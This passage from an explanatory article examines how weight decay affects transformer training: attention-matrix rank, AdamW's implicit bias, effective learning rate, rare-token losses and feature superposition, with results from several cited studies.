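The ranks of the two products also fell as attention decay increased in two larger models. One was a language model with 125 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a text collection. The other was a vision transformer trained for 24 hours on ImageNet, a large image collection. The reduction was noticeable even at λ = 0.1, a common setting used for GPT-3 and LLaMA 2. Nothing else differed between the runs, which is good evidence that weight decay caused the fall in rank. The effect also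 does not require repeated passes through the data or a perfect fit.

Lower rank was not always better. The next table shows some of the language model's perplexities on held-out text for different decay strengths in attention and in the feed-forward layers (the ReLU layers that follow attention). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Feed-forward λ | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
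|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Perplexity was lowest with λ = 0.1 in attention and 0.25 in the feed-forward layers. It was 0.06, or about half a per cent, lower than with 0.25 everywhere, and each perplexity figure has a standard error of 0.03. Raising λ from 0 to 0.25 in the feed-forward layers had a larger effect, lowering perplexity by about 0.4. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that some reduction in attention rank helps and too much hurts. But changing λ has other effects, so these numbers do not show that rank was responsible.

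They also examined the pretrained seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Matching rows of its query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, as did matching parts of its value and output matrices. For each attention head, the nuclear norm of the product almost equalled half the sum of the factors' squared Frobenius norms. A pretrained vision transformer gave similar results. In these models, an L2 penalty would therefore act almost exactly like a nuclear-norm penalty.

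This does not show that weight decay lowered the rank of either model, or even that it balanced the factors. Long, narrow random matrices of the same scale are nearly balanced from the start. For two random matrices of 4,096 by 128, the size of the factors in one LLaMA 2 head, the nuclear norm of the product is within about 1 per cent of the bound. Since gradient flow without decay preserves the imbalance, the factors could have stayed nearly balanced without weight decay. The training runs in which only λ changed are much stronger evidence.

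### Where AdamW can settle

The nuclear-norm result relies on an L2 penalty, but most language models train with AdamW. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved the limit on weights that Mohamadi and colleagues relied on. Under certain conditions, AdamW can converge only to a stationary point of this problem:

minimise L(θ), with no weight larger than 1/λ in size

The limit arises because Adam divides out the size of the gradient. If training uses the whole dataset at every step and the gradient changes slowly, each weight moves by about η in the direction that lowers the loss. With decay, the update for a single weight w with gradient g is roughly

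w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·sign(g)

If g stays negative, w rises until the decay cancels the step, at w = 1/λ. A weight can settle between −1/λ and 1/λ only if g is zero. At convergence, decay therefore limits the largest weights and does not affect the others, while an L2 penalty pulls every nonzero weight toward zero.

The theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable, that every step uses the full dataset and that the weights converge. The learning rate must never rise, and its sum over all steps must be infinite. Adam must also average gradients over a period no longer than the one it uses for squared gradients. Xie and Li give an example in which AdamW converges elsewhere when this last condition fails. If the loss is also convex, the weights converge to the best solution within the limit.

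In a typical language model the limit would rarely matter. At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, and the weights in Kobayashi and colleagues' language model started with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the theorem described such a model, weight decay would barely affect where training ended, but they measured a fall in rank. However, language models stop training long before they converge, and they train on small batches instead of the whole dataset.

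Kobayashi and colleagues start from almost the same equation when they argue that AdamW can end at a stationary point with an L2 penalty of strength ελ. With Adam's small constant ε in the denominator, AdamW can settle only where

λw = −g/(|g| + ε)

The right-hand side is always smaller than 1 in size, so the limit is again 1/λ. But when λw is close to zero, the equation becomes g ≈ −ελw, which is the L2 condition. Xie and Li's version of Adam has no ε, so the L2 penalty disappears. The penalty is tiny even with ε. With λ = 0.1, ε = 10⁻⁸ and w = 0.02, the gradient at the resting point would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ in size.

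Noise from small batches may restore something like a stronger L2 penalty. Suppose a weight's gradient averages g, with random fluctuations of a much larger size s. Adam divides the gradient by about s, so its average step is −ηg/s. This balances the decay when g = −λsw, which is the condition for an L2 penalty of strength λs. If s is similar for all the weights in both factors, the link to the nuclear norm holds again. This argument is rough, because s differs between weights and changes during training. But it would explain why Kobayashi and colleagues found both balanced factors and lower rank with AdamW, which neither of the two convergence results predicts for realistic training.

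### Weight decay and the effective learning rate

Weight decay can improve a language model for reasons unrelated to rank. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue that in language models it mainly affects the speed of learning. These models are usually trained on each text about once, so they have little chance to overfit. When the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the gap between its training and validation losses was close to zero even without weight decay. Yet the final training loss was lower with weight decay, at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, than without it.

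Their explanation starts from the fact that Adam's steps have a roughly fixed length. A step of that length turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so the direction of the weights changes at a rate proportional to

η/‖w‖

They call this the effective learning rate. Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, which keeps the effective rate high. The higher rate speeds up learning but also adds noise, so for much of training the loss is higher than without decay. As the learning rate falls towards the end, the noise fades, and the run with decay finishes with the lower loss.

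To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained the model without weight decay but adjusted η throughout so that η/‖w‖ matched a run with decay. The two loss curves matched from beginning to end when numbers were stored in the standard 32-bit format. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, the run without decay became unstable and diverged midway.

Weight decay also helped keep training stable. With a longer context of 1,024 tokens and η = 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while the same runs in 32-bit arithmetic stayed stable. Adding weight decay prevented the divergence. Lowering η to 0.0006 did too, but made training slower.

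Their experiments with image classifiers, which are trained on many passes through the data, also suggest that a small norm does not explain the benefit by itself. Among networks that ended with the same training loss and weight norm, those that had started with a higher learning rate had lower test errors. The researchers attribute this to noise in stochastic gradient descent, which weight decay maintains by stopping the cross-entropy from falling to zero.

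D'Angelo and colleagues conclude from these results that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning as a direct penalty on complicated solutions. That claim is too broad, because on small algorithmic tasks weight decay alone can move a network from a memorising solution to a general one. The researchers acknowledge that they lacked the resources for truly large-scale experiments.

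The matched run also does not show that weight decay leaves the rank of the attention matrices unchanged, because two networks can have the same loss curve and different weights. Weight decay could lower the rank, as Kobayashi and colleagues found, and lower the loss for another reason. It could also have improved their perplexities mostly by changing the effective learning rate. Measuring attention rank in a run without decay but with a matched effective learning rate would help separate these possibilities.

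### The cost to rare tokens

Weight decay shrinks all token embeddings at the same rate at every step, even when a token does not appear, but a rare token's embedding improves few predictions. For the same reason, an image that appeared only once had a lower threshold in the denoising autoencoder than a feature that many images shared. We therefore expect strong decay to damage predictions of rare tokens first.

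Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, found this pattern in four language models with 270 million to three billion parameters, trained on film reviews. They compared two versions of the training loss. The ordinary version averages over all token occurrences, so common tokens dominate it. The balanced version averages over the occurrences of each distinct token, then weights all tokens equally.

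| λ | Ordinary loss | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

At λ = 1, the ordinary loss was a third higher than at λ = 0, while the balanced loss was two and a half times as large, so anyone tracking only the ordinary loss would miss most of the damage. The models also learned common tokens faster than rare ones, and stronger decay widened this difference.

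At the usual strength of 0.1, though, the balanced loss rises by only 6 per cent. Even at λ = 1, the balanced accuracy falls only from 98.80 to 98.71 per cent, so the models mostly became less confident about rare tokens but still predicted them correctly. An ordinary loss of 0.05 means a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 95 per cent, which is possible here because the models had nearly memorised a small collection. The experiment therefore shows how decay interferes with memorising rare tokens. The effect could be different in a large model that is trained on each text once and must predict new ones.

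Prediction losses do not measure what happens to the embeddings. Pinto and colleagues cite a related 2021 study by Fang and colleagues of classifiers with freely adjustable features and an L2 penalty. When some classes had far fewer examples than others, the output vectors of the rare classes could collapse onto one another, making those classes indistinguishable. If something similar happened in a language model, rare tokens would lose the directions that separate them, while common tokens would keep theirs.

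### Features that share dimensions

Weight decay can also change how many features an embedding represents without changing its rank. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if their vectors are not all perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular vectors, but it can hold five vectors spaced 72 degrees apart, which interfere with each other somewhat. Both arrangements have rank two. If all the vectors have the same length, both also have an effective rank of two, because their two singular values are equal.

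*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay can control this sharing in a toy model with more features than dimensions. A feature counted as represented if its vector was longer than ½. With weak decay, the model represented almost all of the features, so they had to share dimensions. With strong decay, it represented only about as many features as there were dimensions. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the number represented would drop from nearly 1,000 to about 100, even though the embedding matrix could have rank 100 in both cases.

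The change was gradual and occurred for several distributions of feature frequency, including some in which a few features were common and most were rare, as words are in language. The toy model shows that weight decay can determine how many features share an embedding's dimensions. However, it has no transformer layers and uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, so the decay strength at which this happens may differ in a language model.
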